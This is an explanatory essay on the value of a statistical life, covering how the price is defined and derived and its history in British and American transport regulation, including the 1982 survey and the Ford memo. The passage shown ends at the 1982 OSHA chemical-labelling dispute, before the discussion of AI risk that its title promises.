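# The value of a statistical life: how transport regulators price deaths, and whether the method can cover AI risk

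## What a statistical life is and how its price is calculated

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Governments use it to decide how much safety to require. A transport regulator considering a stricter braking standard estimates how many deaths the standard would prevent, multiplies that number by the VSL and compares the result with the cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. In British transport policy, the same quantity is called the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). Economists developed the method for risks such as road crashes, which are small for each person and well documented for the population. Whether it also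 works for disasters, especially a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence whose probability nobody can measure, depends a good deal on what the price measures.

If a road improvement lowers the risk of dying in a crash over the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it prevents one death that year on average. That one death prevented on average is called a statistical life. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) use this example to introduce the idea in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation in the United Kingdom*. The actual number of deaths prevented may differ from the average. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the improvement saves nobody and a 26% chance that it saves two or more people.

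Suppose these people would pay an average of £20 each for the improvement, though one resident might offer £5 and another £60. Together they would pay £2 million, which is the price of preventing one death. Dividing £20 by 1/100,000 gives the same answer. Jones-Lee and Spackman define the VPF as the mean rate at which the people affected would trade wealth for safety.

The same calculation works when a project prevents several deaths. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Andersson and Treich, 2009) gives the example of a city of 100,000 people where a project would cut road deaths from five a year to two, and each resident would pay $150 a year for it. The city could collect $15 million a year to save three statistical lives, so the VSL is $5 million. A VSL estimated for one risk can be applied to another, so a planner who doesn't know what residents would pay for the next road scheme can use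 a figure that researchers have inferred from wages in dangerous jobs or from surveys.

The value of a statistical life is based on willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. The corresponding measure for an increase in risk is the least a person would accept to put up with it. Economists expect the two sums to be nearly equal for tiny changes in risk. Both measures rely on the preferences of the people at risk, rather than on a planner's opinion or the output the economy loses when somebody dies.

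### Statistical and identified lives

The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea widely known in a 1968 essay, which he opened by saying that his subject was "not a particular death, but a statistical death." A particular death is the loss of an identified life, such as that of a trapped miner or a sick child whose name and photograph are in the newspaper. Andersson and Treich note that people readily give money for a young girl who needs expensive care to live a little longer, but that it is hard to win support for a tax rise that would lower the risk of death for many people whom nobody can name.

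The line between statistical and identified lives is blurred. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, base the distinction on how much people know about who is at risk. They imagine a two-stage lottery in which the first stage assigns each person a level of risk and the second determines who dies. Before the first result is known, everyone faces the same odds and the lives are statistical. Once it is known, the lives are identified if the risks differ greatly.

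Learning who bears a risk can reverse a decision, a puzzle that the philosopher John Broome raised in 1978. Hammitt and Treich reduce it to two people, illustrated here with made-up figures. Each person owns £100,000, would otherwise certainly survive the year, and has no use for money after death. A project would expose the pair to an average risk of death of 10%. If neither knows who bears the risk, each needs about £11,100 to accept it. If they then learn that one of them faces a 20% risk and the other faces none, the first needs £25,000 and the second needs nothing, so the average rises to £12,500. A project that brings each of them £12,000 is therefore worthwhile before they learn who is at risk but not afterwards, although the expected number of deaths is the same. If the average risk were 50%, the exposed person would face certain death, and no payment would be enough.

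Hammitt and Treich argue that adding up compensation differs from adding up welfare, because a pound is worth less to somebody who will probably not live to spend it. The difference hardly matters when the risks are small and similar, which is why economists restrict the VSL to small risks spread fairly evenly over many people. The VSL therefore applies to most road safety work, but not, for example, to deciding whether to send a rescue team into a particular mine.

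### The formula

The standard derivation follows one person through one period, say a year. Let w be her wealth and p her probability of dying during the year. Let u(w) be the utility, or well-being, that she gets from her wealth if she lives, and v(w) the utility she attaches to it if she dies, which usually means the value she places on leaving it to her heirs. Her expected utility is

V = (1 − p) u(w) + p v(w)

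Suppose somebody offers to lower p by a very small amount, dp. That moves a sliver of probability from death to life, and her expected utility rises by (u − v) dp. She pays for it with a small amount of wealth, dw. Giving up that wealth costs her u′ dw if she lives and v′ dw if she dies, where u′ and v′ are the marginal utilities, meaning the extra utility from one more pound in each case. On average the payment costs her [(1 − p) u′ + p v′] dw. The most she will pay is the sum at which gain and cost are equal, and rearranging gives

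VSL = dw/dp = (u − v) / ((1 − p) u′ + p v′)

The top of the fraction is how much more utility she gets from living than from dying, at her present wealth. The bottom is the utility she gets from an extra pound, averaged over living and dying according to the probability of each. Dividing utility by utility per pound gives an answer in pounds. The scale used for utility doesn't affect the answer, because doubling every value of u and v doubles both the top and the bottom.

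Economists usually assume that life is better than death and that money is more useful to the living than to the dead. Two results follow. A richer person has a higher VSL because she would lose more by dying and would miss each pound less. A person in greater danger also has a higher VSL because she is less likely to live to spend the money she gives up. This second result is called the dead-anyway effect.

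Suppose her wealth is £500,000, she cares nothing for bequests (v = 0), and u is the fourth root of wealth, a simple case of a family of functions that Andersson and Treich use. The formula then reduces to 4w/(1 − p). If her yearly risk of death on the road is 5 in 100,000, her VSL is almost exactly £2 million. She would pay £20 to cut that risk by 1 in 100,000, as in the road example, and £40 to cut it by 2 in 100,000.

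The £2 million is a rate, like a speed. A car can travel at 60 miles an hour for one second and cover only 88 feet. Similarly, a VSL of £2 million does not imply that she has £2 million or would pay it. If she faced a one-in-two chance of death and a treatment would remove it entirely, multiplying that chance by the VSL would give £1 million, which is twice what she owns. Calculated directly from her utilities, the most she would pay is £468,750.

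Under the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), a person who would pay $1,000 to lower her yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. The department lets analysts assume that she would pay $2,000 for twice the reduction, but warns that this assumption stops holding once the payment takes up a substantial part of her income. Beyond that point the rate needs correcting, which matters a great deal for catastrophes, though very little for crash barriers.

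To extend the formula from one person to public spending, Andersson and Treich model a government that pays for safety out of taxes and wants to spend the right amount. They find that it should keep spending until the cost of preventing one more death equals the average VSL in the population. This holds only if the government can set each person's tax individually and the people who gain the most safety don't have systematically higher or lower VSLs than everyone else. Andersson and Treich think the first condition is hard to defend in practice and the second is unlikely to hold. The average is therefore a workable rule, but it will misstate what people would pay for a programme that mainly protects the rich or the poor.

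### How an agency uses the price

Regulators use this price in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the effects of a rule or project in money and compares the gains with the costs. In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to do this analysis for major rules. The order remains in effect, as Stuart Shapiro, a former White House regulatory analyst, explains in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025). However, a White House memo of October 2025 loosened the procedure for agencies that are removing rules.

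Two invented rules illustrate the calculation, using the current value of $14.2 million per death prevented. The first would require a warning device on delivery vans. Each year it would cost $400 million and prevent 40 deaths. Forty times $14.2 million is $568 million, so the benefits exceed the cost by $168 million and the rule passes. The second would require stronger side guards on trucks. Each year it would cost $600 million and prevent 30 deaths. Thirty times $14.2 million is $426 million, which is $174 million less than the cost, so the rule fails.

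A real analysis would also count injuries, damage to vehicles and lost time, and the department has its analysts repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower VSL. But the main comparison is between the VSL and what each rule costs per death prevented. The first rule costs $10 million per death prevented and the second costs $20 million, and the VSL is between those two figures.

If the agency follows the analysis and drops the second rule, about 30 people a year will die whom the side guards would have saved. These deaths are "accepted" in the sense that the agency knew of a measure that would prevent them, estimated their number, and rejected the measure because it cost more than the price allowed. The term does not imply that the victims agreed to anything or that anyone selected them. A higher price would not eliminate accepted deaths. At $21 million, the agency would require the side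 guards but reject the next costlier measure, which might cost $30 million per death prevented.

Some writers use a harsher name, "statistical murder," but disagree about who deserves it. Hammitt and Treich trace the phrase to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and apply it to societies that spend lavishly on identified victims and neglect anonymous ones. They also cite writers who apply it to permitting any activity, such as spraying pesticide, that puts somebody's life at risk. An agency is guilty in the first sense if it spends carelessly, and in the second if it leaves any risk in place. The 30 deaths from the failed rule would therefore count in the second sense, even if the arithmetic was sound.

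### What the price does not measure

The Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to value reductions in risk, not "life as such," and acknowledges that the term has "often provoked misunderstanding" among both the public and decision-makers. The name can suggest that the government has calculated what a person is worth. Alan Krupnick, an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, describes the VSL as "the value of reducing your risk of death by a little bit." Some experts would prefer a different name. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including the "micromort," a one-in-a-million risk of death. Few people would mistake the value of avoiding one micromort for the worth of a person, since it is $14.20 when a statistical life is valued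 at $14.2 million.

The VSL also differs from the compensation a court awards to a family. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* explains that courts usually start wrongful-death awards from the family's lost earnings and medical costs. That sum replaces income for the survivors and includes nothing for the person who died. If the £500,000 in the worked example represents the woman's lifetime earnings, a calculation based on lost earnings would value her death at that amount, a quarter of her VSL.

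People would pay something for the safety of others, including relatives, but in the standard case those sums should not be added to the VSL. Andersson and Treich report this result, which comes from the economist Theodore Bergstrom. Somebody who cares about her neighbour's well-being as a whole cares about what the neighbour pays for safety as well as the safety itself. She therefore favours a scheme only if it is a good bargain for the neighbour, so her concern never turns a bad scheme into a good one. The exception is a person who cares about other people's safety but not about what it costs them.

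The VSL is not a sum that anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. The same woman would accept an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 for about £20, but she would want £7.5 million for an extra risk of one in two and about £5 billion for nine in ten. Increasing the £20 in proportion to the risk would give only £1.8 million for nine in ten. The figure grows without limit as death becomes certain, because she has no use for money once she is dead.

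## How British and American transport regulators came to price deaths

For decades, British and American officials priced transport deaths by the earnings or output lost, which is called the human capital method. Both countries later switched to willingness to pay, which prices a death by what people would pay to avoid one. Britain's Department of Transport switched in 1988, and the US Department of Transportation had a single value for all its agencies by 1993. The new method raised the price several times over, though British officials set theirs lower than their own survey implied.

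### Lost output in Britain

The British calculations began in October 1953, when officials asked the Road Research Laboratory, a government body, to work out the return on building the M1 motorway. Traditionally, officials would have counted only the business that a new road generated. But a motorway would also prevent crashes, and a crash that killed a worker cost the country that worker's earnings.

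The method counted the deaths of people who earned nothing as an economic gain. PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*, which summarises archival research by C. Troup, quotes an early report's conclusion that such deaths "have to be considered a gain to the community", because nobody had to feed, clothe or house the victims any longer. The laboratory's committee credited housewives with a nominal £280 a year for their work at home. Even so, it estimated in 1954 that the previous year's road accidents had cost the country £72 million overall, but that the accidents that killed women had left it £1,213,000 better off.

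The committee counted net output, which is what a person would have produced minus what she would have consumed. If a housewife was credited with producing £280 a year and consumed a hypothetical £320, her death would appear in the accounts as a saving of £40 for each year she would have lived.

The final study of the M1 counted leisure as well as output. It valued each death prevented at £2,500 and each hour of leisure saved at between two and ten shillings, and it put the savings at 24 lives a year and roughly two million hours. If the hours are also a yearly figure, the lives were worth £60,000 a year and the leisure between £200,000 and £1 million, at least three times as much. This imbalance between time and safety would matter again in the 1980s.

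In 1956 D. J. Reynolds published an estimate of £2,000 per death in 1952 prices, or about £41,000 in 2011 prices. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, he too used net output, and added damage, medical and administrative costs. He left out pain, grief and suffering because he thought it "beyond the competence of economists" to value them. The following year the transport minister told Parliament that the laboratory's latest estimates were about £4,000 for the death of a child and £2,400 for that of an adult (Hansard 1957). The adult figure was probably lower because the average included pensioners and housewives, whose net output was small or negative. The minister added that the figures took no account of human suffering.

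R. F. F. Dawson, who updated the estimates for the laboratory, corrected them twice. In 1967 he pointed out that society supports people after they retire, so it must value their survival. He added £5,000 per death for pain, grief and suffering. He chose that amount because it was the smallest that gave people of every age and both sexes a positive value, not because he had measured suffering. In 1971 he switched from net to gross output, arguing that people who survive enjoy what they consume, so their consumption should not be subtracted from their output. With the suffering allowance updated to £5,270, the price of a death came to £16,750 in 1970 prices, about four and a half times Reynolds's figure after adjusting for inflation.

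By then several economists had objected to the whole approach, arguing that people want safety mainly because they don't want to die, not to protect the country's output. By the early 1970s officials largely agreed in principle. In 1977 a government committee on trunk roads under Sir George Leitch concluded that the Department of Transport should try to find out what an average individual would pay for a lower risk. But there was very little evidence of what that sum was, and the department went on using output. It made one immediate concession, raising the suffering allowance by half in 1978, as the committee had recommended.

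### The 1982 survey and the £500,000 compromise

In 1980 the department decided to look for the missing evidence. It chose to interview people face to face, partly because studies of wages in dangerous jobs leave out people who have safe jobs or none. Some members of its steering group doubted that ordinary people could understand the questions, so researchers first tried them on 120 people in Newcastle, with encouraging results. In June and July 1982 a polling firm interviewed a nationally representative sample and obtained 1,103 usable questionnaires. Michael Jones-Lee helped design the survey, so the account he later wrote with Spackman is partly a defence of his own work.

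Two of the questions produced prices. One asked respondents to imagine a coach journey abroad on which the risk of being killed was 8 in 100,000. Somebody else, such as an employer, had already paid the standard fare. Respondents said how much they would add from their own pockets for a coach that cut the risk by 4 in 100,000, and how much for one that cut it by 7 in 100,000. The other question asked what they would pay for a car safety feature that lowered their risk of dying on the road by 2 in 100,000 a year, and for one that lowered it by 5 in 100,000. The average yearly risk was then 10 in 100,000.

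The researchers discarded nine extreme answers as probable coding errors. They then divided each offer by the cut in risk, which gave these prices per death prevented, in 1982 money:

| Question | Cut in risk | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer coach | 4 in 100,000 | £1,600,000 | £1,240,000 |
| Safer coach | 7 in 100,000 | £1,390,000 | £720,000 |
| Car safety feature | 2 in 100,000 | £2,210,000 | £770,000 |
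| Car safety feature | 5 in 100,000 | £1,210,000 | £500,000 |

Even the lowest of these values was more than three times the department's output-based figure of about £140,000 at the same price level. Most respondents said they had not considered lost output and other direct costs, so the researchers added about £30,000 to cover them.

The table also shows the price per death falling sharply as the cut in risk grows. It should stay almost unchanged, because when risks are this small, doubling the cut should nearly double the offer. The coach medians imply an offer of about £50 for both cuts, although the larger cut was nearly twice the size. Leaving aside those who offered nothing, more than a third of the sample named the same sum for both cuts in both questions. For these people, the price of a death depended on which cut the interviewer mentioned. Somebody who offers £20 for either car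 feature, for example, values a death prevented at £1 million on one answer and £400,000 on the other.

The steering group could not agree on a figure, and the argument went on for years. In 1987 the department asked one of its own economists, M. Q. Dalvi, to review the evidence. Dalvi recommended basing the value on willingness to pay, but using the survey's medians rather than its higher means. The medians implied a value of around £800,000, which he updated to £890,000 in 1985 prices, but he recommended £500,000 in 1987 prices.

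Dalvi was cautious partly because of the insensitive answers, but mainly because of the effect a higher price would have on road building. When the department compared road schemes, it added the value of the time they saved to the value of the casualties they prevented. Its existing price for a death was £180,330 in 1985 prices, so adopting £890,000 would have multiplied the safety benefits by almost five without changing the value of time. Dalvi warned that this "would probably change the present relationship between time savings and accident benefits".

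Two hypothetical schemes of equal cost illustrate his concern. A bypass saves £3 million of travel time and one life, while safer junctions save £1.2 million of time and four lives. At £500,000 a death, the bypass is worth £3.5 million and the junctions £3.2 million, so the department builds the bypass. At £890,000 a death, the junctions are worth more, at £4.8 million compared with £3.9 million for the bypass.

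A wish to avoid upsetting the road programme is a reason to bring in a new price gradually, but it has no bearing on what people would pay for safety. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that the survey figure would have been closer to £1 million if Dalvi had updated it to 1987 prices, so he recommended about half of what his chosen evidence implied. The department adopted £500,000 in 1988. O'Reilly, Hopkin and colleagues, in *The Value of Road Safety*, later described the figure as drawing on "a consensus evaluation of existing research findings". That description omits the concern about travel time, although Jones-Lee and a department economist were among the co-authors.

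O'Reilly and colleagues studied serious injuries, for which the department had commissioned matching research in 1989. Interviewers asked one sample what they would pay for a lower risk of injury, and asked another what risk of failure they would accept in a treatment that could cure one. The best estimates for preventing a serious injury were £273,000 from the first method and £74,500 from the second. O'Reilly and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the payment questions, because respondents had again taken too little account of the size of the risk.

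Since 1988 the department has raised the price of a death each year in line with inflation and output per head. By 2002 it was £1.14 million in 2000 prices, and a minister confirmed that the same figure applied to road and rail (Hansard, 2002). The official value for Great Britain is now £2,411,659, according to Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, whose figures are in 2023 prices despite the title. Pain, grief and suffering, which Reynolds thought economists could not value, make up about two-thirds of the casualty costs of a fatal collision. If Dalvi had recommended £1 million, the British price would now be roughly £4.8 million after the same yearly increases.

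### From bomber crews to statistical lives

In the United States, the argument began with the deaths of airmen. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces it to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. Edwin Paxson's team looked for the mix of bombs and bombers that would do the most damage within a fixed budget of dollars and fissile material. They used a computer to compare more than 400,000 combinations.

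In 1950 the team recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons, to overwhelm the Soviet defences. The Soviets would shoot down many of the planes, but the calculation gave no weight to the crews' lives. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious, partly because of the deaths and partly because they wanted to buy jets.

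The RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer responded with a memorandum on how to count the crews. Training a replacement might cost $10,000, he wrote, but the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 worth of equipment if that saved the man. He proposed using the most the Air Force would give up as the value of saving him. This was already a form of willingness to pay, though the payer was the Air Force. His colleagues disagreed about whether to look for such a figure. In 1960 Charles Hitch and Roland McKean advised analysts to show commanders how many lives would be lost for each saving and let the commanders choose.

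Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, estimated the value of a life from decisions that the Air Force had already made. He did this in his 1963 Harvard thesis on the value of life saving, written under Thomas Schelling and another economist. The Air Force manual told pilots when to eject from a plane with faulty controls and when to try to land it. Following its advice would save some pilots but wreck more planes, and Carlson calculated that the Air Force must value a pilot's life at $270,000 or more. He then examined an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, which the Air Force had expected to cost $80 million to design. He assumed that the capsule would save between one and three lives a year, allowed for upkeep and cost overruns, and obtained minimum values from $1.17 million to $9 million per life. The estimates did not contradict one another, because each was a minimum.

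Carlson also had the figures needed to calculate a modern VSL. He noted that pilots accepted an extra yearly risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000 for an extra $2,280 in pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per death, but he didn't do the division. Banzhaf's explanation is that Carlson saw a pilot's choice about a risk to himself as a separate question from the Air Force's decision about how many men it would lose.

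The civil aviation authorities had meanwhile obtained their own price from a 1962 report that Gary Fromm directed for the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Economic Values for Evaluation of Federal Aviation Administration Investment and Regulatory Programs* (Keech, 1981) reprints the calculation. Fromm assumed that a typical airline passenger was 40 years old with a salary of $13,000, and put the passenger's future earnings at $210,000. He then added $123,000 for the family's loss of support, $28,000 for unpaid services to friends and the community, and $4,000 each for the employer, the government and the airline. The total was $373,000 in 1960 dollars. Fromm had already counted the passenger's earnings in full, so the family's $123,000 counted part of those earnings twice. He defended this by arguing that a man gets satisfaction from supporting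 his family and the family separately gets the benefit.

In 1965 Fromm suggested dividing what people would pay for a change in risk by the size of the change, but he regarded the result as the value of a human life. In a 1968 essay, Schelling set aside the worth of a life as too "awesome" a question for economists and asked instead what a lower risk of death was worth to the people who might die. He quoted Reynolds's remark about the competence of economists and replied that it applied equally to cola and Novocain, since economists can't assign those an objective value either until they look at what people pay or ask them.

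If the preferences that count are those of the people at risk, an agency can judge a safety measure by the sum of what those people would pay for it, which makes the pilot's choice and the Air Force's choice parts of one calculation. Banzhaf describes early published comments on the essay by two economists, one of them Fromm, as "stunningly dismissive".

Banzhaf concludes that the VSL arose from political controversy. The evidence that it came directly from the bombing study is suggestive but incomplete. Schelling worked at RAND in the late 1950s, when Hitch was still using bomber crews as his standard example, but Schelling recalled that the thesis topic had been Carlson's own idea. Carlson could have come across the problem in the Air Force, independently of RAND.

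### From court awards to $530,000

Schelling's idea took more than a decade to reach the FAA's official figures, and then only in part. In the 1970s the agency used $300,000 per death in 1974 dollars, which its staff had projected from payments to the families of air crash victims between 1966 and 1970. A later survey of settlements from 1971 to 1974 found an average of $195,000, but the agency kept the higher figure. Keech presumed this was a compromise with the results of other methods. He also doubted that court awards were a sound guide, because they may depend on how much the defendant can afford or on a wish to punish.

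In 1975 the Department of Transportation's research centre drafted an alternative. It used a study by the economists Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, who had estimated the extra pay for dangerous jobs from data on 907 workers in 37 occupations. Their best estimate was $176 a year for an additional 1 in 1,000 risk of death, or $176,000 per death. Because dangerous jobs also injure people, part of the $176 was compensation for the risk of injury.

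To separate the two, the centre assumed that for every death there were 0.332 cases of permanent total disability, 0.637 of permanent partial disability and two temporary injuries. It valued these at 75%, 10% and 1% of a death. If x is the value of preventing one death,

x + 0.332(0.75x) + 0.637(0.1x) + 2(0.01x) = $176,000

and x comes to $132,063. The centre admitted that some of these numbers were arbitrary. It then added what a death costs other people, such as insurers and taxpayers.

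Ward Keech updated this work for the FAA in 1981. He increased the $132,063, which was in 1967 dollars, by the growth in hourly earnings and recalculated the other items for a 41-year-old air traveller earning $35,200 a year:

| Item | 1980 dollars |
|---|---|
| Extra pay for a risk of death | 330,950 |
| Private life insurance | 30,480 |
| Social insurance | 38,446 |
| Medical costs | 2,256 |
| Lost taxes | 93,974 |
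| Lost charitable gifts and community service | 15,976 |
| Employer's costs of replacement | 7,040 |
| Accident investigation | 10,000 |
| Total | 529,122 |

Keech rounded the total to $530,000. Just over 60% of it came from what workers demanded for risking their own lives, and the rest from losses to other people. For the same traveller, future earnings alone came to about $380,000, so the new method made less difference than it later did elsewhere. Keech noted that published estimates ran from tens of thousands of dollars to several million, and described his own as a lower bound. His estimate was also close to the average court settlement of 1979, about $503,000 in 1980 dollars, which he cited in its favour despite his doubts about courts.

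### The highway safety figure and Ford's memo

Road safety officials kept using lost earnings for longer. In April 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation's road safety agency, put the cost of a death at $200,725 in *Societal costs of motor vehicle accidents, preliminary report*. *What's Your Life Worth?*, in the magazine Mother Jones, later gave the breakdown. Lost productivity accounted for $173,300, or 86% of the total, and the victim's pain and suffering for $10,000. The rest covered such things as insurance administration, legal costs and a $900 funeral. The magazine could find nobody in the government or at Ford who could explain the $10,000 figure.

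Ford used the figure in 1973, when it opposed a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks. The company estimated that the standard would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, at a cost of $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the table from its memo, which rounds the price of a death to $200,000:

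Benefits: 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = $49.5 million

Costs: 12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

The costs were nearly three times the benefits, so by this reckoning the government should drop the standard.

*Pinto Madness* (1977), a Mother Jones exposé of the Ford Pinto, made the memo notorious. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. According to the magazine, Ford put off fixing it for years because an internal cost-benefit analysis had shown that the changes would cost more than they were worth. In the version that became common knowledge, Ford's managers compared the cost of a safer Pinto with the cost of customers being burned, and knowingly left the car unsafe.

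The memo's contents do not fit that story. The heading of its cost-benefit table refers to a rollover test, while the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions. The table covers 12.5 million vehicles, although Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year. The $200,000 was the government's estimate of what a death cost society, and Ford did not try to predict what it would have to pay victims' families. A calculation that used a 1972 figure also could not have guided the design of a car that went into production in August 1970. Mother Jones itself reported that Ford's director of automotive safety had sent the memo to the Department of Transportation. The memo was a submission to a regulator about an industry-wide rule. The law professor Gary Schwartz set out the correction in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, and the legal blog Overlawyered summarises his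 finding that the memo concerned American cars in general.

This does not excuse the Pinto's fuel tank. Mother Jones reported that Ford crash-tested 11 cars before production and that the only three whose tanks stayed intact each had a protective part that Ford left out of the cars it sold. NHTSA moved to recall the Pinto in 1978. The number of people the design killed is less clear. The magazine estimated at least 500 burn deaths, but *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) relays figures from Schwartz that make the car look fairly ordinary. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars on the road each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. For fires after rear-end collisions, the type at issue, another Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate about a fifth above that of comparable cars.

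The weakest number in the memo was the price of a death. With the other entries unchanged, the standard's benefits would have matched its costs at about $689,000 per death prevented, or about $5 million today, since consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973. At the department's current $14.2 million, the standard Ford opposed would pass easily on Ford's own estimates of its cost and effect.

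### One value for the whole department

In February 1981 President Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which made this kind of calculation routine. It required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of every major rule, generally one that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Where the law allowed, agencies could regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's staff, reviewed their analyses. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still required agencies to analyse costs and benefits. Reagan's order did not set a price for a death, so agencies that regulated safety had to find their own.

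The Department of Transportation adopted a common value of $2.5 million in January 1993. The Federal Highway Administration's advisory *Motor Vehicle Accident Costs* recommends a "comprehensive" measure, which infers the value of a life from what people spend to reduce risk. This was far from the approach road officials took in 1972.

For the next 15 years the department adjusted its figure only for inflation, which brought it to $3.0 million in 2002. In February 2008 it nearly doubled the value to $5.8 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) explained that recent research and the practice of other agencies had shown the old figure to be "seriously out of date." A rule that cost $4 million per death prevented would have failed in January of that year, and the same rule would have passed by the end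 of February. The department also began to require analysts to repeat their calculations at $3.2 million and $8.4 million, so an analysis of the $4 million rule would now have to show that it failed at the lower value.

A fuller revision in 2013 raised the value to $9.1 million for analyses with a base year of 2012. The US Department of Transportation still uses the method it adopted then, and each year it updates the 2013 estimate for growth in prices and real incomes. The value for a base year of 2025 is $14.2 million. The department assumes that people who become 1% richer will pay 1% more for the same safety, as does Britain. If prices rose by 3% next year and real incomes by 1%, the American value would rise to about $14.8 million.

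The value has risen by 56% since the 2012 base year. Consumer prices rose by about 40% over the same period, so most of the increase is inflation. The rest, a real increase of about 11%, reflects higher real incomes. The department revises the guidance document itself only when its method changes significantly.

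## The case for one explicit price

The best-known defenders of pricing deaths openly are Schelling; the economist Kip Viscusi, who has spent decades estimating the price; and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama. They make three independent arguments. The first is that governments put a price on deaths whether or not they admit it, so they should state it. The second is that the people in danger should set the price. The third is that using the same price everywhere saves more lives for the same money.

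### Every safety decision implies a price

No government can afford every measure that would prevent a death. If an agency builds a barrier that costs $8 million per death prevented and rejects one that costs $12 million, it has acted as if preventing a death were worth an amount between the two. RAND's economists made this point in 1951, while arguing about bomber crews. In a memo that Banzhaf quotes, they wrote that analysts could simply show the Air Force its options, but whichever one it picked "implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars." They wanted the designers of bombing systems to know that ratio from the start. Carlson noticed the same thing about dams. Building certain dams killed more people than flood control was expected to save, and officials went ahead for the electricity and the irrigated land.

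When nobody states the price put on preventing a death, it can vary widely without anyone noticing. Regulation magazine (1981) reported John Morrall and Ivy Broder's calculations of the average cost per cancer death averted under four standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace regulator: $3.5 million for acrylonitrile, $4.5 million for coke-oven emissions, $18.9 million for benzene and $20.2 million for arsenic. All four figures are for cancer deaths, so the kind of death can't explain the nearly sixfold gap.

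Leaving deaths out of the sum can be worse, because they may then be given no weight, as happened with the bomber crews in RAND's first study. Early in his career, Viscusi criticised cost-benefit analyses that favoured building dams partly because they left out ecological damage. He argues that putting a money value on health and long life gets them considered in such decisions. The sociologist Marion Fourcade objects that economists are only one party to a political debate, and that the public is entitled to reject pricing as demeaning. Viscusi's argument assumes that officials will decide by adding up costs and benefits, in which case they can easily overlook deaths that have no price.

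Viscusi would like companies to use the price too. In 2007 General Motors considered recalling cars with an ignition switch that could turn itself off while the car was moving. It put the cost at about $100 million, but there is no evidence that anyone there estimated how many lives a recall would save. The company later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. A recall in 2007 would have been too late to prevent some of them, but at $9.2 million per death, the Department of Transportation's value in 2014, preventing eleven deaths would have justified the cost.

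Publishing a price also makes it easier for critics to challenge. In a review of Viscusi's 2018 book *Pricing Lives*, Sam Batkins complained that the VSL was too high and that regulators were using ever-higher figures to justify stricter rules. Viscusi defended his $10 million figure in *The VSL Is Not Too High*. That argument would have been much harder to have if an official had weighed deaths against costs in his head, without publishing a figure.

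### Who should set the price

Before Schelling, economists disagreed about whose valuation should count. For ordinary goods it was obviously the buyer's, but some thought that public safety, like national defence, could be valued only through the political process. Nobody would give up their own life for cheaper electricity, so it seemed society had to choose on moral grounds.

Schelling's switch from pricing lives to pricing small risks removed this difficulty, because people trade risk for money all the time. He wrote that those whose lives a project might save "should have something to say about the value of the enterprise."

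Viscusi looked for such trades mainly in wages. According to Marketplace's *How to value a life, statistically speaking*, he finds American workers earn about $1,000 a year more for taking on an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which gives a VSL of $10 million. Elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo also got an extra $1,000, because elephants are the animals most dangerous to keepers. Drivers who switch to smaller cars accept more danger for a lower fuel bill.

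Sunstein asks what happens when officials overrule these choices. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the average person would pay $142 to cut her risk by 1 in 100,000. If a rule makes her pay $200 for that cut, for example by raising the price of a car, it leaves her $58 worse off by her own judgement. If officials reject a rule that would have given her the same cut for $100, they leave her $42 worse off. In either case, they need a reason to think they know better than she does.

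This argument works best when the people protected also pay. If a factory's owners bear the cost of protecting the neighbours, the neighbours may gain from a rule that costs far more than they would have paid themselves. The argument also assumes that people understand the risks they are trading. There is reason to doubt this, because many respondents to the British survey of 1982 offered the same sum for quite different cuts in risk.

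### The chemical-labelling dispute

In 1982 OSHA proposed that employers label hazardous chemicals and keep data sheets explaining what to do if a worker was exposed. Its officials considered life too sacred to price, so they counted the "cost of death" instead, meaning lost earnings and medical expenses. This was the human capital method under another name. By that measure, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the Office of Management and Budget rejected it. OSHA appealed to Vice President George H. W. Bush, and the economist Viscusi was chosen to settle the dispute.

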